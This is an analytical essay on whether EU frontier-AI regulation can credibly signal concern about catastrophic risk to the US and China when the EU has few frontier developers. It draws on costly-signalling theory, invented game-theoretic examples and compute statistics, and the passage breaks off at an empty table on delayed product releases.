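# What AI safety regulation signals when the regulator has no frontier developers

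## What is a costly signal, and which regulators have no frontier developers?

AI safety regulation requires companies that build AI systems to look for dangers in them and reduce those they find. Most of it concerns everyday harms, such as a hiring tool that discriminates or a medical device that misreads a scan. A newer part concerns catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its makers' control. This part applies mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability.

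Foreign governments also take an interest in these laws, because a law can be evidence of what the people who passed it believe. Officials in Washington or Beijing who wonder whether another government sincerely fears an AI catastrophe can look at what it has required of companies. The European Union has gone furthest in writing binding rules for the most capable models, but companies in the United States and China build nearly all of those models. A law that restrains almost no one at home seems to require little sacrifice from the government that passes it, so it may be weak evidence of that fear.

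### Why a rival's sincerity matters

Suppose officials in one country believe that a headlong AI race could end in disaster for everyone, but they have to guess whether their rival agrees. Slowing down makes sense to them if the rival shares the fear and would slow down too, but much less sense if the rival dismisses it and would use the pause to pull ahead.

Wrong guesses could be dangerous. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that a government that expects the worst might attack first, or develop AI more recklessly to keep pace. The hidden fact in their study is a willingness to dominate other states. This is separate from fear of catastrophe, since a government could fear losing control of AI and still hope to dominate others with it.

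Alan Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, are cheap to convert from civilian to military use. Another state therefore learns little about a government's purposes from the existence of such models.

Speeches don't settle whether a government fears catastrophe either. A government that doesn't may still benefit from saying it does, since this might persuade a rival to hold back. Game theorists call this kind of message cheap talk: sending it has no direct cost, so insincere leaders can send it as easily as sincere ones. Trager (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, notes that between strong adversaries, threats that carry no direct cost sometimes cannot change the other side's mind at all. States whose interests overlap can learn a good deal from such messages, but rivals in a race have less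 reason to trust them.

### Signals, types and costs

In economics, a signal is an observable act from which others infer a hidden fact about the sender, called the sender's type.

A used-car dealer knows whether the cars are sound, but the buyer does not, so the soundness of the cars is the dealer's type. "These cars are reliable" is cheap talk. A two-year warranty costs an honest dealer little, because few cars come back, but it would ruin a dishonest one. By offering it, the dealer has tied their hands, which means accepting a cost that falls due only if the promise is false. The dealer might also spend heavily on a showroom. That money is a sunk cost, gone once spent, and only years of returning customers would make it worthwhile, so a dishonest dealer who expects no customer to return would not build the showroom.

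Both acts are costly signals, meaning signals that are too burdensome for an insincere sender but bearable for a sincere one. The size of the burden alone does not make a signal costly in this sense.

The same condition can be written out for governments. Call a government concerned if it takes catastrophic AI risk seriously, and unconcerned if it does not. Let *B* be what either type gains when rivals believe it is concerned. Let *c* be the net cost of a safety law to the concerned government and *k* the net cost of the same law to the unconcerned one. There is a reason for *k* to be the larger number: the concerned government counts a lower chance of disaster as a return on its sacrifice, and the unconcerned government sees only the sacrifice. The law is informative when

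*c* < *B* < *k*.

The concerned government then passes the law and the unconcerned one does not. The types separate, so a rival can tell them apart. If *k* drops below *B*, both types pass the law and pool, so the rival learns nothing from it. European rules draw suspicion because a government with few frontier developers may have a *k* close to zero, since it has very little to lose from regulation.

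Unlike the dealer's cars, a government can also change type. Patell and Guest stress that new people take office and incumbents change their minds. They add that a state's conduct today may be a poor guide to its conduct once AI has made it far more powerful. A statute is somewhat better evidence than a speech, because a successor has to repeal it in public, but it is still indirect evidence about decisions years away.

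The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, gave international relations its standard distinction between sinking costs and tying hands. In Fearon's account, leaders sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. They tie their hands by creating "audience costs", the punishment their own public will inflict if they make a threat or commitment and fail to follow through. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying hands back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make its threats to defend distant interests believable.

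In Fearon's game model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that no leader sends one and then backs down when challenged. Leaders also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. They do better because a leader whose threat succeeds never incurs the audience cost, and the risk is greater because a leader whose threat fails has little room to retreat.

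The historical record fits the model only loosely. Fearon was puzzled that the reasoning that rules out bluffing does not seem to apply in every real case. The historian Marc Trachtenberg later studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial part in any of them. Real acts also mix the two kinds of cost. Branislav Slantchev, another political scientist, argued that military moves both sink costs and tie hands.

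### The two mechanisms that Quek added

Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what it does next. A sender incurs sunk costs when it acts, whatever it does afterward. It incurs the cost of tied hands later, and only if it breaks its word. Kai Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2021), observed that these two differences allow four combinations, and that the literature had named only two of them.

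Quek called one of the missing combinations installment costs, which the sender incurs in the future whether or not anyone challenges it. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost, while guarding and maintaining the base is an installment cost. The other combination is reducible costs, which the sender incurs at the start and can offset later by doing what it said it would do. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo base. The evacuation was a burden at the time, but it would have reduced casualties if war had come, so it made the threat of war more believable.

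Quek notes that some installment costs are irrevocable, but others last only as long as the sender chooses. A signal of the second kind may need something else to tie the sender's hands. Companies bear most of the burden of a safety law year by year as they comply, and a legislature can amend, delay or repeal the law. The law's value as a signal therefore depends partly on how hard it is to undo.

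The 2023 study *Decoding Intentions* applied all four mechanisms to AI. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Can the sender escape it? | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At the time of the signal | No | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms; large investments in testing facilities |
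| Tied hands | Later | Yes, by keeping the promise | National policy statements; votes in international bodies; public commitments to test models |
| Installment costs | Later | No, while the commitment lasts | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the time of the signal | In part, by following through | Investment in more interpretable models; work on AI investment standards |

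Licensing's place in this scheme is debatable. CSET counts it as a sunk cost because everyone can account for it from the start. Much of it looks more like an installment cost by Quek's test of timing, since a licensed company keeps meeting the conditions for years. The company bears the direct expense of a licence, and the government suffers mainly through its own industry's losses. If the company is foreign, most of that loss falls in another country.

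*Decoding Intentions* does not resolve this. Its cases, which were not chosen for that purpose, cover major powers' signalling on military AI, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", and private companies' decisions about releasing language models. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may understand the costs differently from governments and that some signals are unintentional. European legislators may have had no foreign audience in mind when they voted, but a foreign government can still draw conclusions from the vote.

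In December 2017, Quek tested how large a cost must be to make a threat more credible, using 1,707 American adults on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost to X of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. Different groups read about different cost mechanisms. Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry out its threat. With sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, only a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0. With reducible costs, a cost of 2 also made the threat more credible, and a cost of 10 increased its credibility further.

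If governments reacted as these participants did, a safety law with a modest cost would be hardly more persuasive than a costless one. A survey is limited evidence for this, especially since the participants were judging a threat between two unnamed countries. A safety law is closer to reassurance, the attempt to convince another state that one's aims are compatible with its own. Quek cites a study in which members of an elite responded to costly signals much as the general public did, which makes it somewhat more reasonable to apply the survey to governments. By contrast, in an earlier experiment of Quek's, players with strong resolve sank costs more often, as theory predicts, but their opponents were equally likely to give way with or without the signal.

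### Where the frontier developers are

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so where AI chips end up is one indication of who can build such models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates from customs records in its running collection *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. All other countries share the remainder, and much of that is used for purposes other than training frontier models. Dror Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* groups the estimated training compute of individual models by country, using Epoch's data up to August 2026, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

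Counts of models give the same picture. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the notable models of 2025 by the country of the institutions behind them:

| Place | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | 50 |
| China | 30 |
| South Korea | 5 |
| France | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 1 |
| Canada | 1 |
| Hong Kong | 1 |

Europe as a whole had two, compared with 19 for OpenAI alone. The list is hand-picked, and a model can qualify through historical importance or a high number of citations as well as leading performance, so it measures the frontier only roughly. *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026), an opinion column by Soumaya Keynes in The Straits Times, gives a more recent figure of one European model among the top 64 large language models. Stanford's count deserves more weight because it uses a published method, but the two figures agree on the order of magnitude.

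The EU has few frontier developers, but it does have Mistral, a Paris company. Knudsen (2026) reported on its Large 4 model in November 2026, in *Europa tar et stort skritt frem i KI-kappløpet med ny elitemodell*. However, Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, describes European leaders who would leave the race for the most advanced models. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent.

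In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish the activities of companies headquartered in a country from the activities that take place there. They count nine positions in the AI supply chain held by Swiss-headquartered companies, but only one located in Switzerland. Vietnamese-headquartered companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. They write that neither kind of connection establishes government control by itself. A government can therefore have frontier research within its borders without being able to decide what the company doing it builds.

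The EU's main instrument is the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024 that applies directly in every member state. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to their risk. It also places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. The heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. Providers of those models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, under the supervision of the AI Office, a body within the European Commission. As Epoch AI notes, the Act identifies these models using a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 includes 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated to be above the threshold. Two were from Mistral, and the other 31 were from companies based outside the EU. Many of the estimates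 are rough, and 22 further models were too close to call, but no plausible correction would mean that the law falls mainly on European developers.

The United Kingdom has no comparable statute.

### Two answers to the puzzle

One answer is that only a government whose companies lead in AI capability can signal concern about catastrophe by regulating. When it holds those companies back, it gives up capability or loses ground to its rivals. This loss is the race cost, which an unconcerned government would be reluctant to accept. In the inequality above, a leader's *k* is high. A government with little to hold back cannot make the same sacrifice, however sincere it is. On this view, the AI Act may be good law, yet Washington and Beijing may learn almost nothing from it about how seriously Brussels takes the risk of catastrophe.

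The rival answer is that governments outside the race signal through their influence over foreign developers. American companies want European customers, which gives the EU some influence over how they behave. Using it could hurt the EU if a company withheld its newest models from Europe or if Washington retaliated over trade. An unconcerned government would have reason to avoid both, so *k* might be substantial even with no race cost in it.

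The two answers differ on which losses can substitute for lost capability. Under the first, a government with no domestic developers can't make the sacrifice that would have made its law believable. Under the second, it can still sacrifice something else, but its motive becomes ambiguous, since a government that only wanted to hamper foreign competitors might pass much the same law.

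## Must a regulator lead in AI for its rules to be a costly signal?

The claim that only a leader in AI can signal concern by regulating is easiest to examine with a numerical model. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

### A model in which only the race cost counts

Suppose a government regulates its frontier developers whenever it gains at least as much from doing so as it loses in the AI race. Both concerned and unconcerned governments gain 1, because safety rules are popular with voters. A concerned government gains another 6, for a total of 7, because it values a lower risk of catastrophe. The loss is 10 times the country's share of the world's frontier capability, since a country with more capability has more to lose.

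| Share of frontier capability | Race cost | Concerned government (benefit 7) | Unconcerned government (benefit 1) | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | Regulates | Regulates | Nothing |
| 0.5 | 5 | Regulates | Does not regulate | The government's type |
| 0.9 | 9 | Does not regulate | Does not regulate | Nothing |

Concerned and unconcerned governments act differently only when their share of frontier capability is above 10% and no higher than 70%. A government with a 2% share can't show its concern by regulating, because an unconcerned one would pass the same law. This would hold even if the concerned government's extra benefit rose from 6 to 60.

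In the last row, a concerned government with nine-tenths of frontier capability does not regulate, because its benefit of 7 is less than its race cost of 9. A leader's failure to regulate therefore doesn't prove that it is indifferent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how US policymakers routinely cite the race with China when they argue for light regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, said that the way to win was to out-innovate China and not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Politicians could give that reason whether or not they fear catastrophe, so foreign officials learn little from it about which politicians are worried.

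This result for leaders depends on the assumption that regulating is worth the same 6 at every share. A country that trains most of the world's frontier models could presumably remove more of the danger than one that trains very few. If the concerned government's extra benefit were 12 times its share, it would regulate at every share, and a leader that didn't regulate would reveal that it wasn't concerned. A flat benefit makes more sense if rivals would soon build whatever the leader held back, because a larger share would then add little safety.

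Real governments are also less predictable than the ones in the table, so a law usually shifts a rival's belief without settling the matter. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Let *p* be the probability that the rival gives to the government being concerned before it sees the law. Let *a* be the probability that a concerned government regulates, and *b* the probability that an unconcerned one does. After the law passes, the rival's belief should be

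*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose a rival initially believes there is a 0.5 probability that a government is concerned about AI safety. If concerned governments regulate with probability 0.9 and unconcerned ones with probability 0.8, passing a law raises that belief only to 0.53. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it raises the belief to 0.9.

The same rule applies when a government passes no law. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the absence of a law would lower the rival's belief from 0.5 to 0.33, a much larger change than a law would cause. When a government gives up little by regulating, failing to regulate is the more informative choice. For a leader, regulating is more informative. If concerned leaders regulate with probability 0.2 and unconcerned leaders with probability 0.05, a law would raise the rival's belief to 0.8, while the absence of one would lower it only to 0.46.

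So far the model has left out *B*, the gain from being believed. Including it gives an unconcerned government more reason to imitate a concerned one. If *B* is 4, an unconcerned government with half of frontier capability has a total benefit of 5, just enough to cover its race cost. It therefore regulates too, and regulation no longer distinguishes the two types at that share of capability.

An unconcerned government might even value being believed more than a concerned one does, since it could use a rival's pause to pull ahead. Patell and Guest describe a similar problem for the United States. They argue that an aggressive state on course for overwhelming AI power has more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a restrained state has, so it would bear any sunk or installment cost that the restrained state would. In the invented model, if being believed is worth 6 more to the unconcerned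 government than to the concerned one, no share of capability separates the two types. Leading in AI makes a costly sacrifice possible, but rivals may still have good reason to doubt it.

### Reassurance between suspicious states

The same point about the size of the sacrifice follows from a well-known model of reassurance that does not include leadership. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) asked how two states that would both like to cooperate can discover this about each other. He showed that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

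In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) call the two types in Kydd's game benign and hostile, and give the game the following payoffs.

| What happens | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both states cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both states defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

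Both types lose the same amount when their counterpart exploits them, but only a hostile state would rather exploit a cooperative counterpart than cooperate with it. The states play two rounds, and neither knows the other's type. The first-round payoffs are those in the table multiplied by a number α, so an α of 0.5 means the first round matters half as much as the second.

If α is very small, a hostile state cooperates in the first round so that it can exploit the other state in the second, when more is at stake. If α is very large and trust is low, even a benign state defects, because the loss from being exploited would be too great. Between these extremes, benign states cooperate and hostile states defect, so each side learns whether the other is benign or hostile.

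The payoffs in the table fix the limits of this middle range. Suppose each state thinks there is a chance *t*, lower than one half, that the other is benign. The types separate when

2*t* < α < 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

When *t* is one third, any α between two-thirds and 2 works, but when *t* is 0.1, α has to lie between 0.2 and 0.25. Kydd is optimistic because a suitable stake always exists, but very suspicious states have to choose it almost exactly.

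A concerned government resembles the benign state in Kydd's model if it would rather join a rival in restraint than pull ahead alone. But if it has hardly any frontier developers, restraining them is like cooperating in the model's first round when very little is at stake there (a tiny α). A hostile state would cooperate in that round too, so the restraint does little to show that the government is benign.

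Yoder and Haynes tested the game on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. They ran 18 sessions and collected 8,046 observations. Software paired the participants at random and told each one whether they would earn money as a benign or a hostile player. Participants knew nothing about their counterpart except the chance that the person was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second, in which the highest payment was a dollar. Between the rounds, participants guessed their counterpart's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

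Cooperation was a more informative signal when the stakes were higher, as Kydd's model predicts. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in the first round were benign, compared with nearly 85% at the highest. If the three levels of trust came up equally often, half of all players were benign, so cooperation at the lowest stakes was only slightly better than no evidence. Cooperation at the highest stakes was good evidence, but benign players were less willing to risk it. Pairs of benign players therefore cooperated in the second round most often when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

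They still cooperated much less than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, it predicts that two benign players will always end up cooperating. Across all levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate at any stake was just over 40%. The highest rate was 54% when initial trust was high. When it was low, benign pairs cooperated only 20 to 40% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

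Unwarranted pessimism seems to explain part of the shortfall. When cooperating would have served them better, benign players defected in the first round 43.4% of the time. These defectors later identified their counterpart's type correctly in 65% of cases, compared with 79% for benign players who had cooperated.

Students playing for a dollar are an imperfect guide to how foreign ministries behave, and Yoder and Haynes accept that officials might act more rationally. But if officials share some of the students' pessimism, a suspicious government could dismiss a safety law that should have persuaded it. A regulator that starts with little trust abroad would then need a clearer signal than the theory implies.

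### Restraint by a government that has little choice

Kydd's game holds each state's power fixed, apart from the difference in stakes between the rounds. The best support for the view that a regulator must lead comes from considering what happens when power changes. Patell and Guest warn that a state may behave differently once AI has made it powerful. This is one case of a wider problem with rising states, which Yoder (2026) analyses in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*.

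A rising state's cooperation is hard to trust for two reasons. A weak state often has to cooperate with stronger ones whatever its aims, because they would punish it otherwise. A hostile state that expects to grow also has a motive to hide its aims, since open hostility might lead others to block its rise. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order. This could not reassure American observers much, because a China that did want to overturn it would have had good reason to behave the same way. By contrast, a state at the height of its power has probably revealed its preferences already, because it is freest to act on them.

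A government with few frontier developers differs from Yoder's rising state because no stronger power forces it to regulate. But an observer faces much the same difficulty. They see how the government behaves when restraint requires little sacrifice, and want to know how it would behave if it had a leading developer of its own.

Keeping a law may be a costly signal even if passing it was not, because the country's share of frontier capability can grow. If that share rose from 0.02 to 0.2, the country's race cost in the invented model would rise from 0.2 to 2. An unconcerned government, whose benefit is 1, would then prefer to repeal the law, while a concerned one would keep it. Rivals who learned nothing when the law passed could then tell which type of government they faced. For example, they could watch whether the EU relaxed its rules as Mistral or another European company approached the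 frontier.

This test works less well if repeal is difficult. Both types might then keep the law, the unconcerned one because repeal would be too much trouble. Rivals would still not know what the government believed, although they could predict its conduct with more confidence. Voters may make repeal difficult, because a safety law is also a promise to the citizens it protects. They may be less forgiving if that promise is broken than if the government breaks an assurance to a foreign rival. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking such assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish them at all.

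A law that is hard to repeal can also be informative on the day it passes if the government might one day become a leader. Suppose a government with a share of 0.02 thinks it is equally likely to stay there or reach 0.5. Its expected race cost is 2.6, which is more than the unconcerned government's benefit of 1 but less than the concerned government's 7, so only the concerned government would bind itself. This argument doesn't apply to a government that has already decided to leave the race, because it has no chance of leading to put at risk.

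Yoder allows that reassurance is possible and suggests, for example, that a declining power could withdraw from a region to give a rising state more freedom to show what it wants. The argument also explains why honest states sometimes fail to reassure. Restraint meant to calm one rival leaves a state weaker against all its rivals, so even a benign state may refuse it. A benign state may also contribute nothing to a shared good that a stronger state will provide anyway.

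A concerned government without frontier developers might pass no law because it expects the leading countries to deal with the danger, or because it thinks only they can. The lack of a law would then be weaker evidence that a government is unconcerned than the fall from 0.5 to 0.33 in the earlier calculation suggests.

### Costs from outside the race

Yoder agrees that a signal's credibility depends on its cost to an insincere sender. This is also the main argument against requiring the regulator to lead in AI, because that cost could come from any source.

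The invented model includes only the race cost. Let *r* be the sum of all other costs, including foreign retaliation, minus any gains to local firms. At a share of 0.02, the types separate when *r* is above 0.8 and at most 6.8. Regulating could then reveal as much about a government with almost no race cost as about one with half the world's frontier capability.

For rules to be a costly signal, they must impose a loss that an unconcerned government would mind, since otherwise the loss would not deter it from imitating them. As with licensing, a burden on companies counts only to the extent that the government itself would regret it, and CSET notes that a company's incentives may differ from those of its home state.

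### When a domestic choice builds trust abroad

A government with few frontier developers may even have an advantage in sending signals, because it can restrain those developers without fearing that a rival will exploit the pause. The political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors develop the general argument in *The Domestic Sources of International Trust* (*American Political Science Review*, 2026). According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, they argue that domestic policies can reveal a state's intentions without exposing it to exploitation by an untrustworthy rival.

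The central idea is payoff independence, the degree to which a state's gains or losses from a choice do not depend on what its counterpart does. Cutting arms has low independence, because it is much more dangerous if the rival keeps its own. Reforming social welfare has high independence, since foreign governments can do little to change the results. Press freedom falls in between, because a hostile government could use a free press to spread propaganda.

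McManus and her coauthors add independence to a two-round game much like Kydd's. In their version, mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each state and mutual defection is worth 0. A state that cooperates with a defector loses *k*, which is unrelated to the *k* in the earlier inequality. A state that defects against a cooperator receives *L* if it is benign and *H* if it is hostile. β, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how independent a state's first-round payoff is of its counterpart's choice. At 0 the payoff depends on that choice as fully as in arms control, and at 1 it doesn't depend on it at all.

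Consider a benign state that is certain its counterpart will defect in the first round. Cooperating gives it β from the independent part of the payoff and costs it (1 − β)*k* through the dependent part. Defecting gives it β*L*. Cooperation is the better choice when

β > *k* / (1 + *k* − *L*).

McManus and her coauthors use the example *k* = 0.9 and *L* = −0.1, where the negative *L* means that a benign state slightly dislikes exploiting others. This gives a threshold of 0.9/2, or 0.45. If both states' choices are more independent than this, benign states can start to build trust even when each is almost sure that the other is hostile. A larger loss from being exploited raises the threshold, to about 0.73 when *k* = 3.

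Above the threshold, Kydd's range of stakes has no upper limit. A benign state no longer has to begin with small gestures, because no first step is so important that fear of exploitation would stop it. McManus and her coauthors use this to explain the end of the Cold War. Kydd traced American trust in the Soviet Union to foreign policy, above all the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles. McManus and her coauthors point to domestic reforms that began earlier. Mikhail Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, and the number of exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 to 80,000 between 1986 and 1988.

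Their evidence includes statements by American officials who dealt with Moscow. George Shultz, the secretary of state, later wrote that Sakharov's release had impressed some of Gorbachev's most severe sceptics. This is good evidence that officials noticed the reforms and took them seriously. It can't show exactly how much the reforms contributed, because arms talks took place in the same years.

Their other case is South Korea after the military coup of 1961. American officials were unsure whether the coup's leader, Park Chung-hee, who had past Communist ties, would side with them, so they withheld recognition and waited. Park's government suppressed Communists and reformed the economy, largely for its own reasons, and President Kennedy received Park at the White House before the end of the year. In the model, trust can grow this way when one state has an independent choice to make and at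 least moderately trusts the other, which at first gives nothing in return. A government outside the AI race could be in a similar position, passing laws while a country that leads in AI watches and, for now, passes none of its own.

A reform can be ruinously expensive and still be a fully independent choice, as long as foreign governments do not affect its cost. An independent choice is also not necessarily costly to an insincere state. Independence frees a benign state from the fear of exploitation, but a hostile state may still pretend to be benign.

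The payoffs that produce the threshold also determine how much a hostile state loses by pretending to be benign. McManus and her coauthors set *H* at 1.5. When the first-round choice is fully independent, a hostile state that cooperates receives 1 instead of 1.5, a loss of 0.5. It can then gain 1.5 in the second round by exploiting a benign counterpart. Pretending is therefore worthwhile if the state thinks the chance of meeting a benign counterpart is above one in three. If it lost only 0.05 by pretending, a chance above one in thirty would be enough.

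That second figure is more worrying for a government with few frontier developers. McManus and her coauthors explain how to get a sincere but frightened state to act, but this government has little to fear. Its main problem is that an insincere government could easily imitate it. Independence helps its case only if the law is costly in some other way.

### Do AI rules meet the conditions?

For a leader, rules on frontier AI are domestic in form but have low independence, because how much it loses by slowing its own developers depends heavily on whether its rivals slow theirs. This is why Cruz could present regulation as a gift to China. An unconcerned leader can also use low independence as an excuse, saying that it would regulate if it could trust the other side, and nobody can easily prove otherwise.

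A government outside the race needs that excuse less. If it restrains its few developers and its counterpart doesn't restrain its own, it loses little, so *k* is small. With *k* at 0.1 and *L* still at −0.1, the threshold falls to about 0.08, and almost any degree of independence would be enough. Foreign governments can still affect the outcome, for instance by responding with trade measures. McManus and her coauthors treat a domestic choice as only partly independent when another state might respond with sanctions, and the same seems true of AI rules.

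Rules on hiring tools or medical devices protect people at home whatever the US and China do. But concerned and unconcerned governments both value that protection, so these rules do little to help an observer tell the two apart. Only the concerned government places much value on a lower risk of catastrophe, and a country with few frontier developers can't lower that risk much by restraining them. The benefit depends on what foreign developers do, unless the country's law can change their behaviour.

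The other condition is that the domestic choice correlates with the government's aims abroad. McManus and her coauthors give the speed limit as an example of a policy with no such connection. They find that a moderate correlation is enough to build trust, although a stronger one conveys more. Some of the correlation may come from the leaders themselves. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022) show in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that decision-makers' underlying dispositions affect how they weigh the costs of both fighting in a crisis and making certain choices at home.

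By this standard, the parts of the AI Act differ considerably. A requirement for hiring software shows an interest in fairness at work but gives little evidence of views about catastrophe. A duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks from the most capable models is more relevant evidence, because lawmakers who thought such risks imaginary would be unlikely to impose it. It is still weaker evidence than a leading country's decision to hold back a model, which directly reduces that country's capability, much as cutting arms reduces its ability to fight, and is therefore more closely linked to its aims abroad.

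Two things could weaken the correlation for a government outside the race. Legislators who like to regulate any new technology might include catastrophic risks for completeness, without fearing them much. Foreign officials would interpret the law according to their own politics. McManus and her coauthors expect, for example, that democracies and Communist governments will sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same domestic decision, and Yoder adds that outsiders often can't tell which issue an act of reassurance is about.

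If it had frontier developers, even a government that sincerely feared an AI catastrophe might decide that the safest course was to build the most capable models before anyone less careful did.

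## What does the EU give up by regulating frontier AI?

The EU has few frontier developers to hold back, so its regulation is a costly signal only if it gives up something else, such as access to foreign products, trade with the United States or a chance to catch up later.

These losses would fall on different parts of the EU, so national governments may weigh them differently. France has the most to lose from a burden on Mistral, while Germany, the EU's largest exporter to the United States, has the most to lose from an American tariff.

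### What Mistral has to do

The AI Act requires every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, to write technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies that release a model under a free and open licence, as Mistral often does, are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model counts as having systemic risk.

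A company whose model passes the systemic-risk threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce large-scale risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Mistral signed the code of practice, a voluntary July 2025 document that explains how companies can comply. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

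None of these duties limits how large or capable a model may be, so for most models they only take up staff time and perhaps cause some delay. If Mistral needed 30 specialists at €200,000 a year each, they would cost €6 million a year, about 0.35% of the €1.7 billion it raised from investors in September 2025. Mistral would lose much more if it trained a model that it judged too dangerous to release. Most of what the EU could lose in the AI race therefore lies in the future and depends on how dangerous European models become.

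Mistral has complained about the burden. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined dozens of other European business leaders in asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. But companies have reason to oppose even rules that cost them little, and Mistral signed the code of practice the same month.

### Why Europe lags

Some critics think European regulation is an important reason for the lag. *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation*, an essay by law professor Nicoletta Rangone in The Regulatory Review, collects their arguments. Strict duties may discourage experiments and delay new products. Technology also changes faster than legislators can write rules, so legislators keep amending the rules, and companies can't be sure what the law will require. Meanwhile, researchers leave for countries with more money and better career prospects.

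Fixed costs are also a bigger burden for small companies. The same €6 million would be less than 0.02% of the $40 billion funding round that OpenAI announced in March 2025. An American developer can earn money at home while it decides whether selling in Europe is worthwhile, but a European developer would find it hard to give up its home market.

However, the frontier rules came too late to have caused the lag. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, contained no such duties, so it gave investors little reason to stay away in anticipation of them. The European Parliament voted to add them in June 2023, and Mistral announced its first €105 million in funding the day before that vote. Older laws could still have contributed to the lag, such as the EU's data protection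 regulation, which has applied since 2018.

Britain is a rough comparison because it has no law like the AI Act. Stanford HAI did not count more notable models from Britain than from France. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they don't suggest that Britain avoided the lag by being outside the Act.

Money and computing power explain more of Europe's lag in AI than regulation does. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) cites a 2025 US Federal Reserve assessment that found Europe far behind the United States and China in sectors crucial to AI. The United States attracts most private investment in AI, and China has enormous electrical capacity for data centres. According to a June 2026 Commission report, Europe doesn't make many of the components that data centres need, and its five largest cloud providers are all American.

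According to the same report, electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. The higher price alone is probably a minor handicap for training. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that energy made up only 2 to 6% of the cost of developing a frontier model, so tripling the price of power would add 4 to 12% to that cost. The difference in capital is far greater. OpenAI's 2025 funding round was about 20 times the size of Mistral's.

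In 2024, the German company Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest general models and gave a commercial reason. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said having a European language model was not enough to sustain a business.

Europe therefore seems to lose little capability because of the frontier rules. But European leaders may believe it loses much more, and what a signal shows depends on what the sender thinks it is giving up. Rangone notes that the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, warned that dense regulation could deter investment and innovation. If legislators accepted that warning and kept the rules anyway, they were willing to make a larger sacrifice than the one they made. Foreign officials would have to know that legislators believed the warning to interpret the signal correctly.

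Rangone also reports a less flattering explanation, that the Commission regulates because it can't afford to invest on a large scale. In that case, a rival would learn more from the Act about the EU's budget than about its fear of catastrophe.

### Products that arrived late or not at all

When a company withholds a product from the EU, European voters and businesses bear much of the loss. Several companies have released AI products late in the EU or kept them out, but the best-known cases mostly concern laws other than frontier AI regulation.

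| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
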